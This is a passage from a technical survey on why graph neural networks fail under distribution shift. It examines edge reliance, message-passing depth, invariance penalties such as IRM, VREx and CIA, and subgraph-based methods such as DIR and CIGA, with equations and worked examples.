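Label errors can also follow edges. *EDN* (2025) models this with a discussion forum whose users are labelled helpful or not helpful, where an error changes the labels of two connected users together. A graph neural network could mistake such errors for a real pattern because the neighbouring labels appear consistent with each other.

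The number of layers determines how far this process extends. Baranwal (2026), in *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs*, studies a rule that gives less weight to evidence from more distant nodes. Let $\Delta$ be the average number of neighbours, and let $\gamma$ be the probability that a neighbour has the same label minus the probability that it has the other one. About $\Delta^k$ nodes lie $k$ steps away. Their combined signal grows like $\kappa^k$ and their noise like $\kappa^{k/2}$, where

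$$\kappa = \gamma^2 \Delta$$

If $\kappa$ is above 1, distant nodes together provide a stronger clue than near ones. If it is below 1, adding layers soon stops making a difference. The worked example has $\kappa = 0.8^2 \times 16 = 10.24$, but if neighbours shared a label with probability 0.6, $\kappa$ would be 0.64. The proved error bound for $\kappa$ above 1 is informative only when $\kappa$ exceeds 17, so the evidence for smaller values comes from simulations.

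More layers can also lower accuracy. The rule treats evidence from distant nodes as independent even when it is correlated, and in one of Baranwal's examples a third layer raises the error by at least 3.7 percentage points. *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (2024) proves for a similar model that many rounds of ordinary averaging always reduce accuracy, while a corrected version's accuracy rises until it levels off.

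Depth also affects which features the network can use. If only a node's own features and those of its direct neighbours affect the label, a third layer brings in features from nodes that don't affect it. Researchers rarely know the right depth in advance, which is also a problem for methods that penalise differences between environments.

### The same network with and without edges

In the examples so far, the edges carried information about the labels. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues asked what a graph neural network does when it would be better to ignore the edges. A molecule's mass, for instance, depends on its atoms, not on the bonds between them.

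The main synthetic test, the Sum task, uses graphs with 20 nodes and 128 random features per node. The label depends only on the sign of a fixed weighted sum of all the nodes' features. Each pair of nodes is connected at random with probability 0.5, so the edges contain no information about the label. The same architecture reached 94.5% accuracy when trained with these edges and 97.5% when trained with none.

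The network with edges could have matched the one without edges by setting its neighbour weights, $W_2$, to zero. Its lower accuracy therefore shows that training failed to find a better solution. The gap is not due to distribution shift, because the training and test graphs come from the same distribution.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then kept the node features and labels fixed and changed only the edges. A network that ignored the edges would have performed equally well every time, but accuracy varied considerably and was highest on regular graphs, where every node has the same number of neighbours. They also measured the ratio of the size (norm) of the neighbour weights to that of the node's own weights, which was above 1 for every type of graph that had edges, including regular graphs. A high ratio shows that the network is using the edges, but not how much harm this causes.

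The same architecture also scored higher without edges on two real datasets, Proteins and Enzymes. A comparison on eleven datasets gave mixed results. The table shows average scores for GraphConv, a common architecture. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for mol-hiv and mol-pcba, which use other measures. The last column gives scores for graphs made more regular by adding edges between nodes that had few neighbours. The network could distinguish the added edges from the original ones.

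| Dataset | No edges | Original edges | Extra edges added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 74.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Enzymes | 64.2 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| D&D | 77.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| NCI1 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| mol-hiv | 69.5 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| mol-pcba | 15.0 | 20.5 | 22.8 |
| IMDB-B | 70.0 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| IMDB-M | 48.2 | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| Collab | 71.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Reddit-B | 80.9 | 83.2 | 87.0 |
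| Reddit-5k | 52.1 | 50.0 | 52.5 |

The original edges lowered the average score on six datasets and raised it on five. Three of the losses, on Proteins and the two IMDB datasets, are small compared with the variation between runs. The losses of 6 points on Enzymes and 5 on D&D are larger. Adding edges helped on every dataset, and on Proteins, for example, it raised the score above that of the network without edges. The original edges in Proteins probably contained useful information that the network had not used.

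### Why training favours the edges

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues explain this behaviour mathematically for a simple case, a linear network with one layer that adds up the final node representations. A node's features enter the total once through the node itself and once through each of its neighbours. If $\deg(i)$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, the output is

$$w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i \;+\; w_2 \cdot \sum_i \deg(i)\, x_i$$

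where $w_1$ holds the weights for the node itself and $w_2$ those for its neighbours. The correct rule in the Sum task uses only the first term.

Many choices of weights can fit the training data, and the usual training method, gradient descent, favours some of them over others. This tendency is called implicit bias. When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the solution of a max-margin problem, which means that it finds the smallest weights that still classify every training graph with a fixed margin:

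$$\min_{w_1, w_2} \|w_1\|^2 + \|w_2\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y\Big[w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i + w_2 \cdot \sum_i \deg(i)\, x_i\Big] \geq 1$$

On a regular graph where every node has $r$ neighbours, the second sum is $r$ times the first, so only the combination $w_1 + r w_2$ affects the output. Say $r = 10$, there is one feature, and the combination must equal 1. Using only the node's own weight requires $w_1 = 1$, with a squared size of 1. Using only the neighbour weight requires $w_2 = 0.1$, with a squared size of 0.01. The smallest solution is $w_1 = 1/101$ and $w_2 = 10/101$. In general, the smallest solution has $w_2 = r w_1$, so a preference for small weights leads the network to use the edges, and to rely on them more when nodes have more neighbours.

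This does no harm on other regular graphs. If every node in a test graph has $r'$ neighbours, the output is $(1 + r r')\, w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i$. The factor in front is positive, so the output still has the correct sign and the predicted label is correct. The paper proves that the test error in this case is zero with unlimited training data.

The weight the network learns to put on neighbours can do great harm on irregular graphs. In a star graph, every outer node is connected only to the centre. After training on graphs with $r = 5$, the network gives the centre of a 20-node star a total weight of $(1 + 19 \times 5)w_1 = 96w_1$, and each outer node $(1 + 5)w_1 = 6w_1$. The centre therefore counts 16 times as much as any other node, although the correct rule counts them all equally. As the star grows, the centre's features almost entirely determine the prediction while their share of the correct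 sum shrinks towards zero, so the predictions become little better than chance.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a graph neural network's test error can be at least 1/4 even with unlimited training data and a label rule that ignores the edges. In an experiment, they trained a one-layer linear network on graphs with 20 nodes and five neighbours per node. It scored 100% on other regular graphs and on graphs with random edges, but 75.9% on star graphs. On graphs that grow by attaching new nodes mainly to well-connected ones, it scored 98.0% or 93.2%, depending on the number of edges.

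The theorem applies when the edges differ between the training and test data. On regular graphs, the sum weighted by number of neighbours predicts the label perfectly, but on large star graphs it is almost useless. The sum therefore behaves like a spurious correlate, even though the example has no confounder and the label rule never changes.

### Later work on the use of edges

An ideal predictor would never lose accuracy by having access to the edges. *ASEHybrid* (2026) expresses their potential benefit as the information they provide about the labels beyond what the node features already provide:

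$$I(Y; A \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, A)$$

Here $A$ is the set of edges and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the labels $Y$. This quantity can be zero but not negative, so when edges lower accuracy on data from the same distribution, the cause is the model or its training.

Graph neural networks can depend almost completely on edges. *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025) replaced all the node features in a ten-class dataset with random noise. The F1 score of logistic regression, which uses only features, fell from 0.833 to 0.079, while a GCN kept its full performance. This worked because 77.7% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and nodes that share many neighbours end up with similar representations even when the features are noise. The edges were useful here, but a network that depends on them this heavily would be vulnerable if edges in new data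 no longer joined similar nodes.

On other datasets, the edges contribute little. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that a plain neural network ignoring edges matched or beat a graph neural network on Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, three datasets in which connected nodes often have different labels. Whether edges seem to help can therefore depend on the dataset. In *Position* (2025), Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on narrow benchmarks such as two-dimensional molecular graphs.

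Graph neural networks can also learn patterns that are entirely due to chance. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) replaced training labels with random ones. The networks eventually reached nearly perfect training accuracy even when every label was random, but their test error rose sharply.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, try to link overfitting to the number of edges. They show that message passing makes neighbouring representations more alike, which they argue makes the training data easier to fit. They then derive an upper limit on the gap between training and test error for a two-layer GCN. The main term is

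$$\frac{2 L R_1 R_2 B\, \eta}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\eta$ is the number of edges in use, $m$ is the number of labelled nodes, and the other symbols limit the loss function, the weights and the features. With 10,000 edges and 100 labelled nodes, $\eta/\sqrt{m}$ is 1,000, so the limit is usually too high to be informative.

The proof also gives little reason to blame the number of edges. An earlier step contains the spectral norm of the matrix that averages over neighbours, and the paper notes that this norm is 1 for a GCN. The number of edges enters only when the proof replaces the norm with a larger quantity, so stopping one step earlier would give a tighter limit that doesn't depend on $\eta$. Wang and colleagues report that penalising the use of edges improved results on benchmark datasets, which is more direct evidence that limiting their use can help.

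### How much of the failure this explains

Accuracy can also fall on new data when no correlation has changed. In the worked example, a node with 2 neighbours instead of 16 would have a much noisier average, and accuracy would fall from 94% to 71% even if the feature were causal.

That makes some evidence for Premise 1 hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues trained two networks on the papers in Cora with many neighbours and tested them on those with few. The amount of information the representations carried about the labels fluctuated during training, but it was stable when the training and test papers didn't differ in this way. They attribute the fluctuation to spurious correlations that depend on the environment. But having fewer neighbours to average over could by itself weaken the predictions for the test papers.

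To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to restore the original correlation in the test data while leaving the rest of the shift in place, then measure how much accuracy recovers. This is easy with synthetic data, where they know which feature is spurious, but much harder with real data, where they usually don't. The evidence so far supports a weaker version of Premise 1. Message passing can turn a weak spurious correlation into a severe failure, and networks sometimes rely on edges when they shouldn't, but nobody has measured what share of real failures these two effects account for.

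## Learning node representations that hold across environments

The idea of keeping only the relations that hold in every environment comes from statistics, where researchers used it to find causes among measured variables. Researchers later adapted it to neural networks and then to graphs, where some of its guarantees no longer hold.

### From invariance to causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a target $Y$ and a list of measured variables, recorded in several environments. A subset $S$ of the variables is invariant if, for every environment $e$,

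$$Y^e = g(X_S^e, \varepsilon^e), \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X_S^e$$

with the same function $g$ and the same noise distribution $F$ throughout. This is the same condition as for an invariant representation, applied to measured variables. It is purely statistical and doesn't mention causes.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, gets from there to causes in four steps:

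1. Assume that the environments can differ in any way except in how $Y$ arises from its direct causes, and that no hidden variable confounds $Y$ with them.
2. The set of all direct causes of $Y$ is then invariant.
3. Test every subset for invariance and keep those that pass. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the set of direct causes passes with probability at least 95%.
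4. Whenever it passes, any variable that belongs to every passing set must be a direct cause.

Suppose free time makes students like basketball, and liking basketball makes them post about games. Two universities differ in how much free time students have, but not in these two relations. Free time passes the test on its own, and so does the pair of free time and posts. The empty set fails because more students like basketball at one university. Posts alone also fail, because this difference makes a post stronger evidence of liking basketball there. Free time is the only variable in both passing sets, so the method identifies it as a cause and leaves open whether posts are one.

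Methods for neural networks usually choose the most accurate invariant set. Such a method would also keep the non-causal posts, which would cause errors only where students had different posting habits.

With only one environment, there are no differences between environments, so the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes. As environments are added, the set of identifiable causes can grow but not shrink. In yeast cells, for example, Peters and colleagues found that the activity of one gene varied more when experimenters had knocked out other genes, so the empty set failed. Once they took the activity of a second gene into account, the difference was no longer significant. The method could therefore identify only the second gene as a cause, and it would identify none if some set without that gene also passed.

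This method is hard to apply to graphs because its tests assume independent observations, and neighbouring nodes are often dependent, as Lee and Ogburn showed. If this dependence makes the tests wrongly reject the true set of causes, the sets that remain may all share a variable that isn't a cause. There are also too many subsets to test. Twenty variables have over a million subsets, and Cora has far more than twenty features.

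Researchers can sometimes split a single dataset into several environments. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the split is based on a variable that $Y$ doesn't affect. In a citation network where $Y$ is a paper's subject, researchers might be able to split the papers by year of publication, but probably not by number of citations, because some subjects attract more citations than others.

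### Two penalties for neural networks

In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns a representation instead of choosing among measured variables. The goal is a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. With the usual loss functions, this means the average label for a given value of the representation is the same in all of them.

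Checking whether a classifier is the best possible requires a separate optimisation for each environment, so in practice researchers use an approximation called IRMv1. Let $L_e(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ in environment $e$. IRMv1 minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} L_e(w \cdot f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The number $w$ multiplies all the model's outputs. The penalty is zero if no small change in $w$ would lower the loss in any environment, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

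Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) instead penalises differences in the loss itself:

$$\operatorname{mean}_e L_e(f) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}_e L_e(f)$$

If a model has a loss of 0.2 at one university and 0.6 at another, training with VREx narrows the gap, even if this raises the average loss somewhat. This can penalise a model that uses only the causes, because labels may be noisier at one university than at the other.

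Both penalties require a label for the environment each example comes from, but not a causal diagram. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that such criteria don't explicitly rely on a structural causal model, even though researchers often use one to justify them.

### How a wrong model can pass

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that IRMv1 can fail with only two features. The label and both features are each +1 or −1. The first feature matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table shows the average squared-error loss of three models.

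| Environment | Ordinary training | First feature only | IRMv1, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 80% match | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, 75% match | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, 10% match | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relied on the unstable feature even more than ordinary training did. Its model outputs about 0.96 when both features are +1, and about 0.29 when only the first is +1. When only the first is +1, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so the representation is not invariant. The penalty is still zero, because scaling all the outputs up or down wouldn't help when they are slightly too large where the features agree and too small where they disagree.

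More training environments don't solve this if they resemble the existing ones. IRMv1 produces the same model however many environments there are, as long as the second feature matches the label more than about 72% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured images of digits with the same frequencies, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. It did much better than ordinary training on the original version of that task, designed by Arjovsky and colleagues.

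The penalty is also sensitive to sampling error. In another example, the first feature disagreed with the label 25% of the time in each of three environments, and IRMv1 found the right model. Kamath and colleagues then changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for the second feature, as might happen in a finite sample. With the strongest penalty, the only model left was one that always outputs zero.

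Even exact invariance may not determine which model to use. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two invariant models, each based on a different feature. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ depends on the environment. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second model, which does worse than the first wherever $\theta_e$ is positive.

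Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments IRM needs. In their model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while $d_e$ others have averages that depend on both the label and the environment. If the data are a linear mixture of all these features, IRM recovers the best invariant model when there are more than $d_e$ environments, apart from degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer, some model that uses environment-dependent features also satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the best invariant model.

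Suppose there are two environments and two unstable, equally noisy features. For nodes with label +1, the features average 1 and 3 in one environment and 3 and 1 in the other. For nodes with label −1, the signs are reversed. The features' sum averages 4 for label +1 and −4 for label −1 in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. In a third environment, where the features average −2 and −1 for label +1, the sum would predict the wrong label. If the training data included that environment, the sum would violate the constraint.

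A nonlinear model can also have a small penalty while still relying on unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training data, and all the features elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny because hardly any training examples fall outside the region where it uses only stable features. But in an environment far from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, more than 90% of its predictions can be wrong. The proof shows that such a model exists, but doesn't show that training would find it. Similar results hold for VREx and related penalties.

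*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) again found that IRMv1 doesn't reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to spurious features. It proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond the training environments to imitate a more varied set. This improved results in small simulations and with large networks, but it assumes that new environments differ from each other in roughly the same ways as the training environments do.

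### Making environments from a single graph

Node classification usually starts from one graph with no record of environments, so neither penalty applies directly. In 2022, Wu and colleagues proposed Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM) to address this. They motivate it with a simple model of a citation network, where the label is a paper's research area. The label depends on a stable feature $x^1$, such as publication venue, averaged over the paper and its neighbours. An unstable feature $x^2$, such as a citation index, depends on the labels of the same papers and on the environment.

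Suppose a one-layer network gives these features the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The ideal weights are 1 and 0, but Wu and colleagues show that ordinary training gives

$$\theta_1 = \frac{1+\sigma_e^2}{2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_e$ measures how much the unstable feature shifts between environments. If $\sigma_e = 1$, the unstable feature gets a weight of 0.33. If $\sigma_e = 3$, it gets only 0.09, so ordinary training relies on it most when the training environments differ least. According to Wu and colleagues, minimising the variance of the losses gives the ideal weights instead.

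EERM creates the environments that this requires:

1. It starts with the observed graph and $K$ editors, which are small models that can each add or delete a limited number of edges. The features and labels of the nodes stay the same.
2. Each editor produces its own version of the graph, and the graph neural network computes its loss on every version.
3. The editors learn to make the variance of these $K$ losses as large as possible. An edge is either present or absent, so ordinary gradients don't apply. EERM uses REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that makes an edit more likely if it led to a good result.
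4. The network then updates its weights to make the variance and the average of the losses small.
5. The editors and the network repeat these steps in turn.

If $G^{(i)}$ is the graph from editor $i$, the network minimises

$$\operatorname{Var}_i L(G^{(i)}, Y) + \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} L(G^{(i)}, Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of the average loss.

EERM works only if its edits change spurious relations and leave causal ones alone, which the editors' training objective doesn't ensure. Suppose students take up basketball because their friends invite them. An editor could raise the variance in loss across environments by deleting those friendships while the labels stay the same. The network would then learn to ignore friends who do influence the label. EERM can also change only which neighbours' features reach a node, not a spurious feature of the node itself.

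### When the number of hops is unknown

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, argue that graphs create a further problem for IRMv1 and VREx, even when the environments are known. They generalise the citation model so that causes can lie several steps, or hops, away:

$$Y^e = (\tilde{A}^e)^k X_1 + n_1, \qquad X_2^e = (\tilde{A}^e)^m Y^e + n_2 + \epsilon^e$$

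Multiplying by $\tilde{A}^e$ roughly averages each node's value with those of its neighbours in environment $e$. The label $Y$ therefore depends on the causal feature $X_1$ of nodes up to $k$ hops away, and the spurious feature $X_2$ depends on labels up to $m$ hops away. The terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are noise, and $\epsilon^e$ is a disturbance that depends on the environment.

Without a graph, the equations become $Y = X_1 + n_1$ and $X_2 = Y + n_2 + \epsilon^e$, and both penalties work. Consider a model that predicts $\theta_1 X_1 + \theta_2 X_2$. If $X_1$ and the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\epsilon^e$ is independent of them with an average square of $v_e$, the squared error is

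$$L_e = (\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2 + (1 - \theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2 + \theta_2^2 v_e$$

Only the last term differs between environments. VREx requires the losses to be equal, so if $v_e$ varies, $\theta_2$ must be 0. The derivative in IRMv1 also contains $\theta_2^2 v_e$, so it can't be zero in every environment unless $\theta_2 = 0$. Minimising the average loss then gives $\theta_1 = 1$.

On a graph, the network also has to find the right number of hops. Suppose it averages the causal feature over $s$ hops and ignores the spurious feature, so that $\theta_2 = 0$. The IRMv1 penalty is then zero only if $\theta_1 = 0$ or, in every environment,

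$$\theta_1 = \frac{(\tilde{A}^k X_1) \cdot (\tilde{A}^s X_1)}{\|\tilde{A}^s X_1\|^2}$$

If $s = k$, the right-hand side is 1 everywhere; otherwise it depends on the edges. Suppose the label depends on nodes up to two hops away but the GNN averages over only one hop. In a large graph without short loops and with independent features, the formula gives about 0.78 if every node has two neighbours and 0.26 if every node has ten. No single $\theta_1$ fits both values, so the penalty penalizes a model that correctly ignores the spurious feature. Using the wrong number of hops also makes the losses unequal, which causes a similar problem for VREx.

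Wang and colleagues conclude that both penalties have solutions with $\theta_2 \neq 0$. The correct solution, with $s = k$, $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, is still possible because its IRMv1 penalty is also zero, but that doesn't show whether training would find it. In their proof, they fix the lower-layer weights at values that give the wrong number of hops, then argue that once the top-layer weights stop changing, nothing makes the lower ones change either.

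That step is doubtful because the proof treats the derivative of the network's output with respect to each lower weight as equal to the output. Each layer sums a part from the node and a part from its neighbours, and the derivative with respect to the neighbours' weight contains only the neighbours' part. This derivative generally doesn't equal the output, so the proof doesn't show that a network able to adjust its number of hops would get stuck.

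The argument is stronger for designs such as the GCN, where the number of layers fixes the number of hops. To estimate the right number, Wang and colleagues trained GCNs of different depths on two citation networks. The most accurate depth ranged from one layer to five, depending on the dataset and the type of shift. If that depth is also the causal one, using the same depth everywhere would often be wrong.

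### Aligning nodes of the same class

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment (CIA). It adds a penalty for differences between the representations of nodes that have the same label but come from different environments:

$$\operatorname{mean}_e L_e + \lambda \operatorname{mean}_{(i,j)} \|\phi(i) - \phi(j)\|$$

Here $\phi(i)$ is the representation of node $i$, and the second average covers all such pairs. Suppose two basketball fans at different universities have the same amount of free time but friends of different ages. The network can make their representations equal by leaving out the friends' ages, and it can keep free time because that is the same for both fans.

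CIA assumes that the causal pattern around nodes of a given class is the same in every environment. Under this assumption and the data model above, Wang and colleagues prove that CIA removes the spurious feature and finds the right number of hops. A network that outputs zero for every node would also achieve perfect alignment, so the prediction loss has to rule that out.

The assumption is strong. If students at one university like basketball because they have free time, and students at another because their friends play, CIA would push the network to discard both causes. CIA also differs from IRM in what it tries to keep the same across environments. CIA does this for the distribution of the representation given the label, and IRM for the distribution of the label given the representation, a distinction drawn by Rosenfeld and colleagues. If the rate of posting about games among fans is the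 same in every environment, and so is the rate among non-fans, posts meet CIA's criterion. But a post is weaker evidence that someone likes basketball where fewer people do, so IRM would reject posts used on their own.

If the penalty is too strong, the representations collapse and become nearly the same for every node. Wang and colleagues showed this on a synthetic graph with four classes, two causal features and two spurious ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, CIA's accuracy fell to 25% after about 50 rounds of training, no better than guessing. CIA had removed most of the spurious information by then, but the causal information was disappearing too. Within each class, the variance of the causal part of the representation was 0.061 with $\lambda = 0.05$ and 0.011 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

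Aligning fewer pairs reduced the damage. When CIA compared only directly connected nodes, its accuracy after 200 rounds was 35% instead of 25%, and the variance was 0.23 instead of 0.0003. *DivIL* (2025) describes a related problem with invariance penalties in general, which it calls over-invariance. Because the penalty is computed only on the training environments, it can cause the model to discard minor invariant features as if they were spurious.

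CIA needs to know the environments, so Wang and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't, called CIA-LRA (Localized Reweighting Alignment). Without environment labels, any such method needs some other clue to what is spurious, and CIA-LRA takes it from the labels of nearby nodes. It compares nodes of the same class $c$ that are within a few hops of each other, and gives each pair the weight

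$$\frac{\sum_{c' \neq c} |r_i^{c'} - r_j^{c'}|}{d(i,j)\, |r_i^c - r_j^c|}$$

before rescaling. Here $r_i^c$ is the share of the nodes around $i$ that belong to class $c$, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps between $i$ and $j$. The method treats the mix of other classes nearby as a sign of spurious features, and the share of the node's own class as a sign of causal ones. It therefore aligns two nodes most strongly if they differ in the former but not in the latter.

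Suppose the label is a person's favourite sport, and two basketball fans are two steps apart. Around one of them, 60% of people prefer basketball, 30% football and 10% swimming. Around the other, the figures are 50%, 10% and 40%. The weight is (0.2 + 0.3) / (2 × 0.1) = 2.5. If the second person's figures were 20%, 50% and 30%, the weight would be (0.2 + 0.2) / (2 × 0.4) = 0.5.

On the synthetic graph, CIA-LRA kept its accuracy well above chance at the penalty strength that made CIA collapse. The evidence that nearby labels indicate which features are causal is weaker. To test this on Cora, Wang and colleagues used features from a network trained with VREx as examples of causal features. They found that nodes with similar proportions of same-class nodes nearby also had similar features. But their theory says that VREx may keep spurious features, so the features they compared may not have been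 causal.

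## Separating a graph into a causal part and a spurious part

In graph classification, each input is a whole graph, so a model can take a simpler approach than in node classification. It can find the part of the graph that determines the label and ignore the rest. In a molecule, that part might be a functional group, a few atoms that give the molecule a property such as acidity, and the rest might be the scaffold they are attached to. Lu and colleagues consider this approach natural for whole graphs but often too coarse for node classification, where message passing makes each node's representation depend on its neighbours.

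### How the model builds a graph

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, set out the model that most of these methods use. A hidden variable $C$, which the environment doesn't affect, produces the invariant subgraph $G_c$. Another hidden variable $S$, which the environment $E$ does affect, produces the spurious subgraph $G_s$. The observed graph joins the two subgraphs. Leaving out noise terms, the label is $Y = f_{\text{inv}}(C)$, and the spurious part follows one of two equations:

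$$S = f_{\text{spu}}(C, E) \quad \text{(FIIF)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad S = f_{\text{spu}}(Y, E) \quad \text{(PIIF)}$$

With fully informative invariant features (FIIF), $S$ gives no further information about the label once $C$ is known. With partially informative invariant features (PIIF), $S$ depends on the label itself, so it can contain information about the label that $C$ lacks.

Suppose the invariant part points to the correct label 75% of the time. Under FIIF, if the spurious part copies the invariant part 90% of the time, the invariant part is still right 75% of the time, whether or not the two agree. Under PIIF, if the spurious part copies the label 90% of the time, the invariant part is right 96% of the time when the two agree and 25% of the time when they disagree. So under PIIF, a network predicts the training labels better if it uses both parts, no matter how much data it has.

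The methods share a design with two modules. One selects a subgraph $\hat{G}_c$, usually by scoring the edges, and the other predicts the label from it. Ideally they would solve

$$\max I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{G}_c \text{ independent of } E$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Since graph datasets often don't record $E$, most methods replace the condition with something they can calculate from the graphs and labels.

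Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, a later paper with the same lead author, test such replacements on a very simple kind of data, two-piece graphs:

1. A fair coin sets the label $Y$ to +1 or −1.
2. The invariant piece is one of two shapes. It matches the label with probability $1 - \alpha$.
3. The spurious piece is also one of two shapes. It matches the label with probability $1 - \beta_e$, where $\beta_e$ depends on the environment.
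4. Random edges join the two pieces.

The pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$ describes an environment, and $\alpha$ is the same in every environment. For example, the invariant piece could be a small motif shaped like a house or a cycle, and the spurious piece a larger base shaped like a tree or a wheel. House and tree match the label +1, and cycle and wheel match −1. In the environment (0.2, 0.1), the motif matches the label in 80% of graphs and the base matches it in 90%.

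### Swapping parts between graphs

If the base doesn't matter, replacing it with the base of another graph should leave the label unchanged. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, build a method called DIR on this idea:

1. A graph neural network scores every edge. The top-scoring edges, for instance 40% of them, form the supposed causal part, and the remaining edges form the supposed spurious part.
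2. A memory bank stores the spurious parts of all the graphs.
3. DIR pairs each causal part with spurious parts from the bank and keeps the label of the graph that supplied the causal part.
4. One classifier predicts from the causal part and another from the spurious part. During training DIR multiplies their outputs, so that the spurious classifier can absorb the bias.
5. For new graphs DIR uses only the classifier for the causal part.

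DIR trains with the VREx objective, which is the average loss plus a penalty on its variance. Each inserted part acts as an environment, so DIR needs no environment labels. However, the swaps only make sense once the split is roughly correct.

Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that DIR can remove the true signal when its first guess at the causal part is wrong. Pooling equal numbers of graphs from the environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) gives (0.25, 0.15), so the base matches the label in 85% of graphs and the motif in only 75%. A network trained to find the most predictive part will probably choose the base. DIR then keeps each base with its label and inserts motifs from random graphs. Half of these motifs are houses and half are cycles, so the swaps turn (0.25, 0.15) into (0.5, 0.15). The base still matches the label in 85% of the new graphs, but the motif matches it in only 50%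 and no longer helps predict it.

DIR's objective does not push the network to correct this mistake, because the wrong split scores better than the correct one. If the classifier relies only on the base, its loss is the same whichever motif DIR inserts, so the variance is zero, and its error rate is 15%. The correct split would also have zero variance, but its error rate would be 25%.

This can't happen if the motif alone determines the label, because no other part of the graph could then predict the label better. Wu and colleagues' test dataset, Spurious-Motif, has this property. It contains 18,000 graphs, each with one of three motifs and one of three bases.

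### What graphs of the same class share

CIGA, the method from the 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues, looks for the subgraph that graphs with the same label have in common. Two acidic molecules from different laboratories may have quite different scaffolds but the same acidic group. In its simpler version, CIGAv1, the selected subgraph must satisfy

$$\hat{G}_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat{G}_c| \leq s_c} I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \mid Y)$$

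where $\tilde{G}_c$ is the selected subgraph of another training graph with the same label, and $s_c$ is the size of the invariant part.

As written, this condition does not favor any subgraph over another. If the two graphs are independent draws from the same class, neither gives any information about the other once the label is known, so the mutual information is zero for every choice of subgraph. This weakens CIGA's guarantee of finding the invariant subgraph, because the proof depends on the mutual information term. In practice, CIGA replaces that term with a contrastive loss that does distinguish between subgraphs, by making the representations of selected subgraphs similar if their labels match and dissimilar if they don't.

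It favours whichever part is more strongly correlated with the label. In the environment (0.2, 0.3), two graphs with the same label have the same motif with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ and the same base with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so the motif is the better choice. In the environment (0.2, 0.1), the figure for the base rises to 0.82, and CIGA would choose the base. The 2022 paper rules this case out by assuming that

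$$H(C \mid Y) \leq H(S \mid Y)$$

In words, knowing the label leaves no more uncertainty about the invariant part than about the spurious part. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the label comes from $C$ alone. But under PIIF the spurious part comes from the label, and it can follow the label more closely than $C$ does if the labels are noisy.

CIGAv1 also needs $s_c$ as an input, because without a size limit it could select the whole graph. CIGAv2 drops the limit and adds a term to the objective that increases with how informative the leftover part is about the label, provided that the leftover is never more informative than the selected part. Spurious pieces in the selected part would then contribute more to the objective if they were moved to the leftover.

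Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, object that this reward can mislead CIGAv2. They divide the spurious part's information about the label into a unique portion, which the invariant part lacks, and a redundant portion, which both contain:

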